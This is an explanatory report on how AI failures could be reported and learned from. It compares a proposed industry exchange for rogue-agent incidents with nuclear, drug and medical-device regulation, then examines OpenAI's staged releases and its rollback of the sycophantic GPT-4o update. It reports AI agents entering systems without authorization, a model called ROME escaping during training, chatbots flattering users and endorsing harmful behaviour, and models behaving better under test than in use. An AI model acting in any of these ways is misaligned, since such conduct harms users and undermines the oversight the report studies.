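The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would be much closer to an incident-reporting system. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker NVIDIA launched in July 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

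Members would have to report an AI system that gets into someone else's system without authorization, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. It would be no excuse that the agent, or the people running it, believed the target was a simulation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive set out the proposed timetable:

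1. The member tells affected organizations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours if there is a credible exposure of their data.
2. It sends SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
3. It publishes a preliminary factual report within 30 days, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.
4. It provides an update on its repairs within 90 days.

This would be a large change from current practice. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, counted 59 publicly reported incidents in which AI agents did harm their operators did not intend. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, and only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. These figures exclude incidents that companies never disclosed, so the real record is presumably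 worse.

SAFE would also ask members to preserve the evidence investigators need. According to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026), this includes prompts, records of the agent's steps and tool use, the versions of the model and its safeguards, credentials, human approvals and a complete timeline. An NVIDIA vice president told Axios that the harness, the software through which an agent acts, is the equivalent of a flight recorder. SAFE would look for failures that recur across reports and recommend controls. If agents kept reaching real systems by accident, for example, it might recommend blocking all network traffic by default and automatically stopping an agent whenever its permitted scope is unclear.

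Near misses may be the most useful failures to share. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), security specialist Jacob Krell points out that the usual system for disclosing software flaws assumes there is a flaw to patch. An agent that uses access it should not have gained may leave nothing to patch, and if it tries to cross a boundary and fails, nobody publishes the attempt.

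Membership would be open to cloud providers, customers and independent researchers as well as developers, which could partly solve the problem of private logs. Flores mentions an agent called ROME, which escaped during training at the Chinese company Alibaba. A cloud firewall caught it, and the training team at first assumed the escape was an ordinary security incident. A cloud provider that belonged to SAFE could report such an event even if the developer had missed it.

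SAFE does not appear to have begun. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, published the draft for comment on August 4 and took over the alliance's governance in September. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists SAFE as a current request for comments, and the alliance had not announced a launch by November 2026. Joining the alliance does not mean agreeing to report. When the software company GitLab joined in October, its announcement, *Building AI security in the open* (2026), did not mention SAFE.

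The bigger gap is in the alliance's membership. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent at its launch, as StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted, and OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined when the draft came out. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reports that both do work with NVIDIA on Akrites, a Linux Foundation project that coordinates repairs to open-source software. But a developer can more easily share a flaw in someone else's code than evidence that its own model broke into a company. In September OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing such incidents and said no industry-wide standard existed.

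Gabriel Accascina, who wanted SAFE's lessons to be public by default, also worries about who gets to define an incident. The draft admits governments only as "non-controlling observers" and gives international public institutions no role. He compares this with the management of internet addresses, where the private sector took charge after 1998 and the arrangement took nearly twenty years to gain international legitimacy. He wants bodies such as the OECD to help design the incident categories now, without access to the confidential reports.

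### How far the nuclear comparison holds

AI developers compete much more directly than the utilities did. A lesson about controlling agents could help a rival release its next model sooner, and the evidence that SAFE calls for could expose how a company builds its products. Suppose a developer would win $20 million of business by withholding what it learned about a flaw while a rival struggled with the same one. If sharing again lowers the chance of an industry-wide accident by half a percentage point, the accident would have to cost the developer at least $4 billion for sharing to pay off.

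AI developers are also less likely than nuclear operators to be hurt by a competitor's failure. A household could not switch to another utility after Three Mile Island, but a business can switch AI models after a scandal, so one developer's failure may even increase its rivals' sales. That could change if governments restricted the whole industry after one company's failure. Nuclear operators already faced that prospect because they could not run a reactor without a license, whereas American developers need no federal license to train or release a model.

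The number of companies also matters. Only 26 utilities owned American reactors when the oil spill commission reported, and the commission saw this as one reason INPO would be hard to copy in the oil industry. The Forum is small enough for its members' chief executives to meet in one room. SAFE has more than 120 sponsors, and a company in a group that size can more easily keep quiet about its own failures while learning from everyone else's.

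No insurer backs either scheme. The oil spill commission considered having an INPO-style body share its evaluations with insurers and regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). An AI insurer could offer lower premiums to companies that report and fix their failures. But if it relied only on the number of reports, it would charge honest companies more. INPO avoids this problem by sending teams to inspect plants.

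Government backing is also much weaker. The US government's AI testing center has $10 million a year, no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that existing reporting rules do not reliably lead to independent investigations or to lessons for the rest of the industry. The Peach Bottom case suggests that in these conditions, a company that doesn't mind its peers' disapproval can ignore them for years. SAFE also offers little reward for cooperating, since the draft has no safe harbor that would reduce penalties for companies that report in good faith.

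### Antitrust law

American antitrust law is a fairly weak reason for competitors not to share failures, although companies sometimes cite it as a reason not to cooperate on safety. It prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce the law, said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Frontier Model Forum wrote its information-sharing agreement to comply with antitrust law, and its members have shared information under it without a special exemption. They would run a greater legal risk if they also exchanged prices or release dates.

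Agreeing to slow down is legally much harder, because competitors would be limiting what they offer customers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed intentionally slowing frontier development. He also asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate. The FTC's chairman was suspicious of the request.

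That suspicion has a precedent. In the 1950s American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the agreement to avoid competing over the devices and to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. An antitrust waiver for AI developers could guard against this by covering only specified safety measures, expiring after a fixed period, and requiring companies to give the FTC records of their discussions. Developers don't need a waiver to start telling each other how an agent escaped.

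## Medicine: adverse-event reports and pre-approved changes

Unlike an AI developer, an American drug company cannot sell a new product until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the test results and approved it. The company must then keep reporting harm after the product is on sale. Hospitals have tried to copy aviation's confidential reporting, with disappointing results. More recently, the FDA has begun approving some updates to AI-based medical devices before the manufacturer makes them, a procedure meant for software that keeps changing.

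### Drugs: trials before sale, reports afterward

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the system for new drugs as "approval regulation". The regulator requires a company to run tests before each new step and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. A company tests a drug on animals, then on healthy people to look for basic toxicity (Phase I), then on patients to find out whether it is safe and works (Phases II and III). The regulator's power to refuse approval gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would. Companies also need approval for future drugs, so even one with a profitable product wants a good reputation at the FDA.

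Congress built this system over more than half a century. A 1906 law let the government remove a drug only after it was on sale. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had sold without safety testing, and the next year Congress required evidence of safety before sale. In 1962 it also required proof that a drug works. The 1962 law also made companies report adverse reactions to the FDA, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues).

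Adverse-event reports are needed after a drug goes on sale because trials are too small to find rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Manufacturers must therefore report the serious reactions they learn about, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

The FDA can count the suspected cases of harm in these spontaneous reports, but it can't calculate a drug's rate of harm from them because they don't show how many people took the drug or how many cases went unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of underreporting, and the median study found that 94% of adverse reactions went unreported.

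Suppose a million older people take a painkiller for a year (the numbers here are invented). Without it, 10,000 of them would have a heart attack, and the drug raises this to 14,000. If doctors report 1% of the heart attacks, the FDA receives 140 reports instead of the 100 it would receive if the drug were harmless. To recognize that the extra 40 reports represent 4,000 people, the FDA would need to know the normal number of heart attacks and the reporting rate. A drug that causes liver failure in healthy young patients is much easier to spot, because even a few reports look strange.

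### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999 and caused harm of a kind that is hard to detect from spontaneous reports. The first strong signal came instead from a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients. Merck, the manufacturer, had results by March 2000. In the final count, 20 patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts and that Vioxx had not harmed them. The trial could not settle the matter because it had no placebo group.

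The FDA and Merck took until April 2002 to add the finding to the drug's label. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial of whether it prevented colon polyps happened to include a placebo group. Patients on Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as patients on the placebo. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That figure is rough, but the delay clearly did great harm. Somebody had noticed and recorded the problem by 2000, but for the next four years the company and the regulator had two explanations for it and no trial designed to test which was right.

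In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to order studies and label changes after a drug is approved. It also told the agency to monitor health records actively, which led to a system called Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own patient records, run the FDA's queries on them, and return summary results. The records include people who took the drug and had no problem, so they supply the denominator that adverse-event reports lack. Gailmard and colleagues note that Sentinel started with a narrow set of adverse events and expanded later. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a similar system for vaccines, repeats its analysis as new data arrive, so it can detect a problem sooner. Health records can't replace trials, because people who take a drug may already be sicker than people who don't.

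When a regulator approves a drug on the promise of later research, the manufacturer has little reason to hurry that research once the drug is earning money. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

### Why hospital reporting disappointed

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year. It recommended reporting systems modeled on aviation's, and the Department of Veterans Affairs soon hired NASA to run one. Other hospitals built their own. England set up a national database that eventually received about two million reports a year.

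Staff nevertheless reported little of the harm. Classen and colleagues (2011) had reviewers search the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals for clues to harm, such as an antidote or an unplanned operation. This search and two other methods found 393 harmful events, of which staff had reported 4. For the inspector general of the US health department (2012), reviewers identified harm from the records of a national sample of Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2008, and asked the hospitals which events they had on file. Their reporting systems had captured about 14%. Most often, staff had not thought of the unreported event as something to report.

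A follow-up on patients from October 2018 found that hospitals still missed half of the harm, although this figure counted detection by other surveillance systems as well as by reports. Hospitals investigated few of the events they captured, and even fewer led to improvements. In interviews with 11 patient-safety experts, Mitchell and colleagues (2016) heard that hospitals processed reports badly, doctors took little part, and staff rarely saw anything happen as a result. NASA's aviation reporting system pays experienced pilots and controllers to read reports. Many hospitals copied its form without an equivalent staff, then filled their systems with reports of familiar events such as falls.

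Near misses are more common than preventable harm, but the ratio varies too much between studies to serve as a benchmark. Bates and colleagues (1995) followed about 4,000 adult admissions at two hospitals for six months, using daily chart reviews and reports from nurses and pharmacists. They found 194 medication errors that could have injured someone but didn't, and 70 preventable injuries, a ratio of about 3 to 1. Kaushal and colleagues (2001) applied a similar method to 10,778 medication orders for hospitalized children and found 115 near misses and 5 preventable injuries, or 23 to 1. If unpreventable injuries are also counted, the ratios fall to 0.8 to 1 and 4.4 to 1. An AI regulator that used a fixed ratio to judge whether companies were hiding near misses would therefore wrongly accuse some and fail to catch others.

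The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects American hospitals that analyze their mistakes. A hospital can send reports and analyses to a Patient Safety Organization, a body the government has listed for this purpose. With narrow exceptions, patients who sue the hospital cannot obtain this material, and anyone who improperly discloses it risks a fine. The hospital may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith. The Act does not protect medical records or other information that exists separately. Courts have had to decide where the protection ends, and in 2017 Florida's supreme court ruled that the protection did not cover incident reports that state law already required.

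A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis of why an agent failed while leaving the agent's logs available to courts and investigators. Engineers would then have one less reason not to write down what they think went wrong. The hospital evidence suggests that the rule would achieve little unless someone also had the time and authority to act on the analysis.

### Approving updates in advance

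Manufacturers of medical devices normally need the FDA's permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits a hip implant better than an AI model that improves with new data. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application.

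FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts, which the FDA's August 2025 reissue retains:

- A description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- A modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with the results it must achieve before release. The protocol can also cover monitoring after release and when to go back to the old version.
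- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and describes how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the model's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original's.

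Suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 3 percentage points. The retrained version gives a third fewer false alarms and detects 89% of emergencies. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection rate runs from 2.5 points worse to 0.5 points better. Even a 2.5-point drop is within the margin, so if the manufacturer has followed the rest of its protocol, it updates the label, tells users and releases the new version.

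In the FDA's other scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model and unexpectedly finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise the new ability, but the plan includes no method for testing predictions, so the company has to file a new application. Changing the test can also put an update outside a plan. In a separate example about ventilator settings, the manufacturer makes a change that the plan lists but needs a new application because it measures accuracy against a different reference standard from the one it promised. Selling a device that departs from its plan can lead to seizure of the device or an injunction.

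The FDA's example compares each update with the original device. If each update only had to come within 3 points of the previous version, five updates could each lose 2 points and reduce detection from 90% to 80%. Under the FDA's comparison, the second of these updates would fail because it would be 4 points below the original.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update under such a plan. Fibresolve reads chest scans to help diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, and its second version also considers age, sex and lung capacity. The researchers, some of whom work for the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, three more than the old one, and raised fewer false alarms. These gains were small enough to be chance, but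 the plan did not require an improvement. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original, detecting more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly clearing more than 80% of those without it. It also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old version on either measure, which is a generous margin for software that detects fewer than half of the cases.

Outsiders can't always judge whether a plan is strict. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* describes one for sleep-analysis software that lets the manufacturer change the model and its pre- and post-processing to improve performance. Less is public about some other plans. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts changes that a provider defines in advance, but according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, it doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

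### Recalls and reports for AI devices

The FDA had authorized more than 1,500 AI-based devices by June 2026, but evidence on how they fail is patchy. Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 devices and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. The link between validation and recalls may not be causal, and a recall can concern a part of the device other than the AI, but the early timing suggests that better testing before sale would have caught some problems.

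Reports of harm are less informative than recalls. Babic and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI devices, and nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI devices and judged that 108 might involve the AI, while another 148 contained too little information to tell. A doctor who sees a wrong result may not know whether the model, the scanner or a colleague caused it.

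The reporting system also misses gradual declines in a model's accuracy, which can happen as a hospital's patients or equipment change. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after sale, notes that the FDA's database cannot capture this decline because it isn't a reportable event. Finding it requires someone to keep checking a sample of the model's answers against what turned out to be true.

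### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval regulation would work for frontier AI if governments copied it unchanged from medicine. A drug is an identifiable molecule, and every patient takes the same one. But customers can retrain a general-purpose model or connect it to software that lets it do new things, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product. Reports are also harder to combine, because a failure in one version may not apply to another.

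Drug trials work partly because regulators know what to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from medicines for decades, for example, and can define it, count it and estimate its probability in patients with a particular disease. A general-purpose model has no fixed use or patient population, and there is no agreement on which result would show that it is safe enough. Developers can hire people to provoke bad behavior, but these tests mostly cover scenarios someone has already imagined. Similarly, regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug molecule, a model may also behave better in a test than in use.

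Approval would also have to come earlier. A drug that fails its trials usually harms nobody afterwards, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model, or the model could do damage inside the company. A veto over public release would come too late for these risks, and Carpenter and Ezell ask whether some training runs should need approval as well.

Change control plans answer much of another common objection, that AI models change too often for anyone to review them. A standard FDA drug review takes about ten months after the agency accepts the application, and a developer can release several models in that time. Under a change control plan, the developer could commit to a fixed set of tests for routine updates, compare each update with the version that a regulator had reviewed, and promise to restore the old version if harmful behavior rose above a set limit. This might work well for a new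 safety filter or a small round of retraining.

Pre-approved change plans would work much less well for a major new model. Like the patient monitor that learned to predict emergencies, such models usually have abilities that nobody specified in advance, and under the FDA's logic each of these abilities would need a new application. A plan broad enough to cover them would come close to permitting any release. The plans could spare a regulator from reviewing minor updates, but it would still have to decide what evidence a major release needs, and Carpenter and Ezell think nobody yet knows how to do that.

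The paper leaves open the possibility of an approval system for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and lighter rules for AI, including reporting, could produce the measurements that a later approval system would need. The paper acknowledges that this gradual approach has a serious flaw if the worst harms come first.

Monitoring after release probably transfers to AI better than approval does. Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with mandatory reports of a few narrowly defined, severe events and taking voluntary reports of the rest. Wei and Heim would collect reports from many sources, as the system for pesticide injuries does from farm workers, poison control centers, doctors and laboratories. AI developers also have a record of how often people use the product, which the FDA lacked with Vioxx. A regulator could copy Sentinel by asking every developer to search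 its own logs for a type of failure and return the number of cases and the total number of uses, without handing over users' conversations. Unlike the insurers that answer Sentinel's queries, which don't make the drugs, an AI developer would be counting its own failures, so the regulator would need someone independent to check the count.

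## Learning from public release: GPT-2 to the GPT-4o rollback

American AI developers decide how to release their models because they don't need an equivalent of FDA approval. Since 2019, OpenAI has released models gradually to learn from how people use them. In April 2025, it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, withdrew it within days, and published an unusually frank account of why its tests had missed the fault.

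### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and said it would not release the full version because it feared people would use it for disinformation or phishing emails. It instead published a much smaller version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Over the next nine months it released three larger versions, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters.

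*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) calls this a staged release. OpenAI would study what happened after it released the smaller versions before deciding whether to release the larger ones. For example, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The second-largest version scored 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, says this small difference made the company more inclined to release the largest version. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, although another partner had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda.

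OpenAI noted in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that Hugging Face and the researchers behind GROVER, a similar model, had also held back their largest models. But other developers released models bigger than GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished its staged release, so stopping in November would have protected very little. OpenAI never found a reason to stop, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would have.

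Once OpenAI had published GPT-2, it could not control who used the model. In 2020 it kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and let approved customers use it through an application programming interface (API), which passes text to the model and returns the answer. OpenAI (2020) said it chose this approach because the API would bring in money, give small firms access to a model too large for them to run themselves, and let the company cut off anyone who misused the model.

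Two years of running the API gave OpenAI its best evidence that use reveals problems that research misses. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), its staff wrote that they had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code. The hundreds of people they stopped from misusing GPT-3 had a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. Staff had also limited the length of the model's answers, because earlier propagandists had written long articles. Relaxing the limit for a few customers made little difference to violations of the company's rules, and staff came to think that short posts might be the greater risk. These are OpenAI's own findings, published with few figures, but it would have been hard to learn them from a laboratory test.

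ChatGPT came out free of charge on November 30, 2022. OpenAI (2022) asked users to report problems it did not already know about and offered API credits as prizes. GPT-3 had started with a small group of approved customers, but ChatGPT was open to the public from the first day. OpenAI still called this iterative deployment, since the model was only a modest advance on ones already in use. OpenAI now moved in steps mostly from one model to the next, and less by gradually widening access to each one.

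OpenAI has made two main arguments for this approach. The first, from *Our approach to AI safety* in 2023, is that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." The second is that gradual release gives society time to adapt. In March 2025, OpenAI went further in *How we think about safety and alignment*, arguing that if AI improves continuously, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because people learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

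That post also attributed the caution over GPT-2 to OpenAI's earlier belief that powerful AI would arrive in a sudden jump. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly the company's head of policy research, accused it of rewriting history. The documents from 2019 support him. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and used what it learned from each step to decide on the next, which is iterative deployment with long pauses. The pauses matter to both of OpenAI's arguments because, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes, substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

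### The flattering update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had already updated the model several times. To make an update, its engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them. They do part of this work through reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

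The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two accounts, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The updated model praised people too much, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which researchers call sycophancy.

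Before release, OpenAI put the update through its usual checks. The offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no pre-release test measured it. OpenAI gave the good evaluation and A/B results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

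The rest took just over a week:

- On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began sending out the update, and by Friday it had finished.
- By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery.
- On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
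- On April 29 it published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.
- On May 2 it published the fuller account.

The loop worked much better after release than before it.

| Step | What happened | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Survive the failure | OpenAI still had the old version. Its accounts don't estimate how many people acted on bad advice. | Mostly |
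| Notice it | The tests missed it. Users and staff noticed within two or three days of release. | Only after release |
| Record it | Testers had an impression but no measurement. Users later supplied plenty of examples. | Only after release |
| Reach someone who can act | The testers' unease reached the people deciding on the launch, who overruled it. After release, the same company acted on complaints within days. | Only after release |
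| Find the cause | OpenAI offered an early assessment that several combined changes were responsible. | Partly |
| Make a fix | It changed the instructions, then restored the old version. | Yes |
| Pass the fix on | It published what it had learned, but no other developer had to use it. | Partly |
| Check the fix | Restoring the old version removed the update's effects. A test for sycophancy was still to come. | Partly |

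Users played a large part in the rollback. OpenAI withdrew the update after widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI was also watching its own signals that weekend, so it might have found the fault without the public complaints, but probably later.

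A larger A/B test might not have helped. Suppose, in an invented example, that 60 of every 100 users prefer the flattering version, including 5 whom it encourages to do something harmful. Testing a million users instead of a thousand would measure the 60% more precisely and make OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. OpenAI needed a different measure, such as how often the model endorsed a plan it should have questioned.

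OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes recruit volunteers for an earlier round of testing, announce even small updates along with their known limitations, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop using ratings in training.

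The software developer Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem, the analysis that technology companies write after a service breaks down. The second account is more informative than most of what AI developers publish about their failures, but OpenAI was investigating itself. An outside investigator with the powers the NTSB has in aviation would have had the test results and training records, and could have checked whether the ratings were to blame.

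### Did OpenAI solve the problem?

OpenAI removed the April update, but ChatGPT and its competitors were still sycophantic a year later, though less severely. A study by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, published in *Science* in March 2026, found that all 11 leading AI systems it tested were sycophantic to some degree. On average, they affirmed a user's actions 49% more often than people did, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. When users described harmful or illegal behavior, the systems endorsed it 47% of the time, as reported in The Indian Express' *Top AI chatbots endorsed harmful user behaviour in 51% of cases*.

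The researchers also had about 2,400 people discuss personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic one were afterward more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. Making the chatbot's tone more neutral without changing the content did not change these effects. A developer could therefore train away the gushing praise that made the April update notorious and leave the more harmful content in place.

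The study is limited evidence about OpenAI's fix. It did not compare ChatGPT before and after the rollback, so sycophancy may have fallen substantially and still been common. One of its comparisons used members of a Reddit advice forum, who may be quicker to blame someone than a friend or counselor would be.

Later evidence is weaker. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* (to "glaze" is to flatter) found users divided over whether ChatGPT had improved, and described five short tests. In one, ChatGPT agreed "in part" that social media had made people happier, then "broadly" agreed with the opposite claim in a fresh conversation. That is a small shift, and five tests can't show much. In October 2026, eighteen months after the rollback, *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* (Coirault, 2026) still described flattery as a recurring fault,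 but reported that a research team had found a way to curb it.

The feedback loop was fast at correcting one bad version, because OpenAI could undo an update in a day, but slow at correcting the underlying cause. People trust and prefer chatbots that take their side. OpenAI could not change that preference as easily, and it gives every developer a commercial reason to keep some of the sycophancy.

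### Why the rollback was possible

The GPT-4o case was unusually easy to learn from because the problem appeared within a few messages and anyone could understand it from a screenshot. Few screenshots would reveal a chatbot that made people slightly more dependent on it over a year, and a model that behaved well whenever it detected a test would be even harder to catch.

OpenAI also ran ChatGPT's models on computers it controlled and had kept the previous version, so it could switch back quickly. Boeing could not have returned every 737 MAX to an older design overnight. Most of the damage from the ChatGPT update also stopped once OpenAI withdrew it. Restoring an earlier model would not undo the damage if an AI agent had deleted a company's records or broken into its network.

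Developers lose this control when they publish a model's weights, its trained parameters, for anyone to download. They can release a corrected version, but they cannot make anyone use it. If 10,000 organizations have downloaded a model with a dangerous flaw and 90% of them install the correction within a month, 1,000 still have the flawed version, probably including any that want to exploit the flaw.

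A developer can also lose control of a model by accident. In 2022 Stability AI first ran its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků of the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) gives the leak of Meta's LLaMA model as another example. He adds that people can strip the safety training from a model for as little as $200.

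OpenAI (2024) gave the US government a similar argument. OpenAI and Microsoft had detected hackers working for foreign governments who were using OpenAI's models, and had cut off their access. If OpenAI had published the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI seeing them. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells access to its models, but it is true that published weights cannot be recalled. OpenAI also acknowledged that open weights have advantages, such as letting outside researchers study how a model works internally.

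Open weights also protect users from bad updates. A business that runs its own copy of an open model can test a new version before adopting it, and can refuse one that flatters users as the April 25 update did. When one company controls the model everyone uses, its fixes and its mistakes both reach everyone quickly.

### Objections to learning from the public

Many critics object that the company learns while the public bears the risk. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle and so did not announce it, which left users no chance to avoid it. Janků cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose threats to some early users and attempts to seduce others appeared only after release. He thinks competition encourages developers to release too soon. He wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build and to demand assurances of safety before anyone develops them.

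Some real use is necessary, because OpenAI's own predictions about GPT-3 were poor and regulators deciding in advance would have to rely on similar predictions. But that doesn't justify going from a small A/B test to every user in two days. One percent of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been 5 million people, probably enough to produce many complaints about a problem this obvious. Holding the update at that level for a week would have spared the other 99% and barely inconvenienced OpenAI.

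Another objection is that users can approve of responses that harm them. Someone in a quarrel, for example, can enjoy hearing that he is right. The *Science* study warned of "perverse incentives", since the feature that causes harm also keeps people using the product. OpenAI defends ratings on the grounds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That seems right, but it supports using ratings to find faults more than training a model to earn good ones.

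In the April case, ratings used as a reward probably made the model more sycophantic, and a small group's approval helped persuade OpenAI to launch it. Users' complaints then helped OpenAI discover its mistake. The complaints were more useful than the ratings or the approval because users described what the model had done and why it was wrong, and because readers with no stake in the conversation could judge for themselves.

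Release may also commit a company to a product, the problem Collingridge illustrated with cars. Hardly anyone depended on the new version three days after its April release, but people might have after a year. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many users protested that they missed it, and within days the company restored access for paying customers. If OpenAI had then discovered a serious fault in GPT-4o that users liked, removing the model would have been much harder than the April rollback.

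OpenAI argued in a 2022 post that commercial incentives and safety often align. Its revenue pays for safety research, and customers strongly preferred models trained to follow instructions, a method its researchers first pursued for safety reasons. But the post also warned that what is good for the user may not be good for society. Sycophancy is a good example, though it may not even be good for the user.

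### Fewer people supply the feedback

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the risks outweighed the benefits. By March 2025 it expected it might have to limit some models to trusted users. In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos's strongest abilities for breaking into computer systems, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-6 Astra. That September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for "extreme caution" and said the company would withhold further scaling as needed.

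Restricting access is sensible when a single user could do serious damage, and it is closer to GPT-2's staged release than ChatGPT's launch was. Professional defenders can test a model against real systems they are responsible for. They are also much better than the average ChatGPT user at telling a working attack from a plausible-looking one, so their reports may be more useful than thousands of thumbs-down ratings.

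But selected users are also a narrow group. OpenAI learned how people actually misused GPT-3 from sellers of dubious medicines, whom no developer would have chosen as testers. Selected users may also hesitate to criticize a company publicly if they want to keep their access. Their experience is weak evidence of what happens when the same abilities reach people who would not have been selected.

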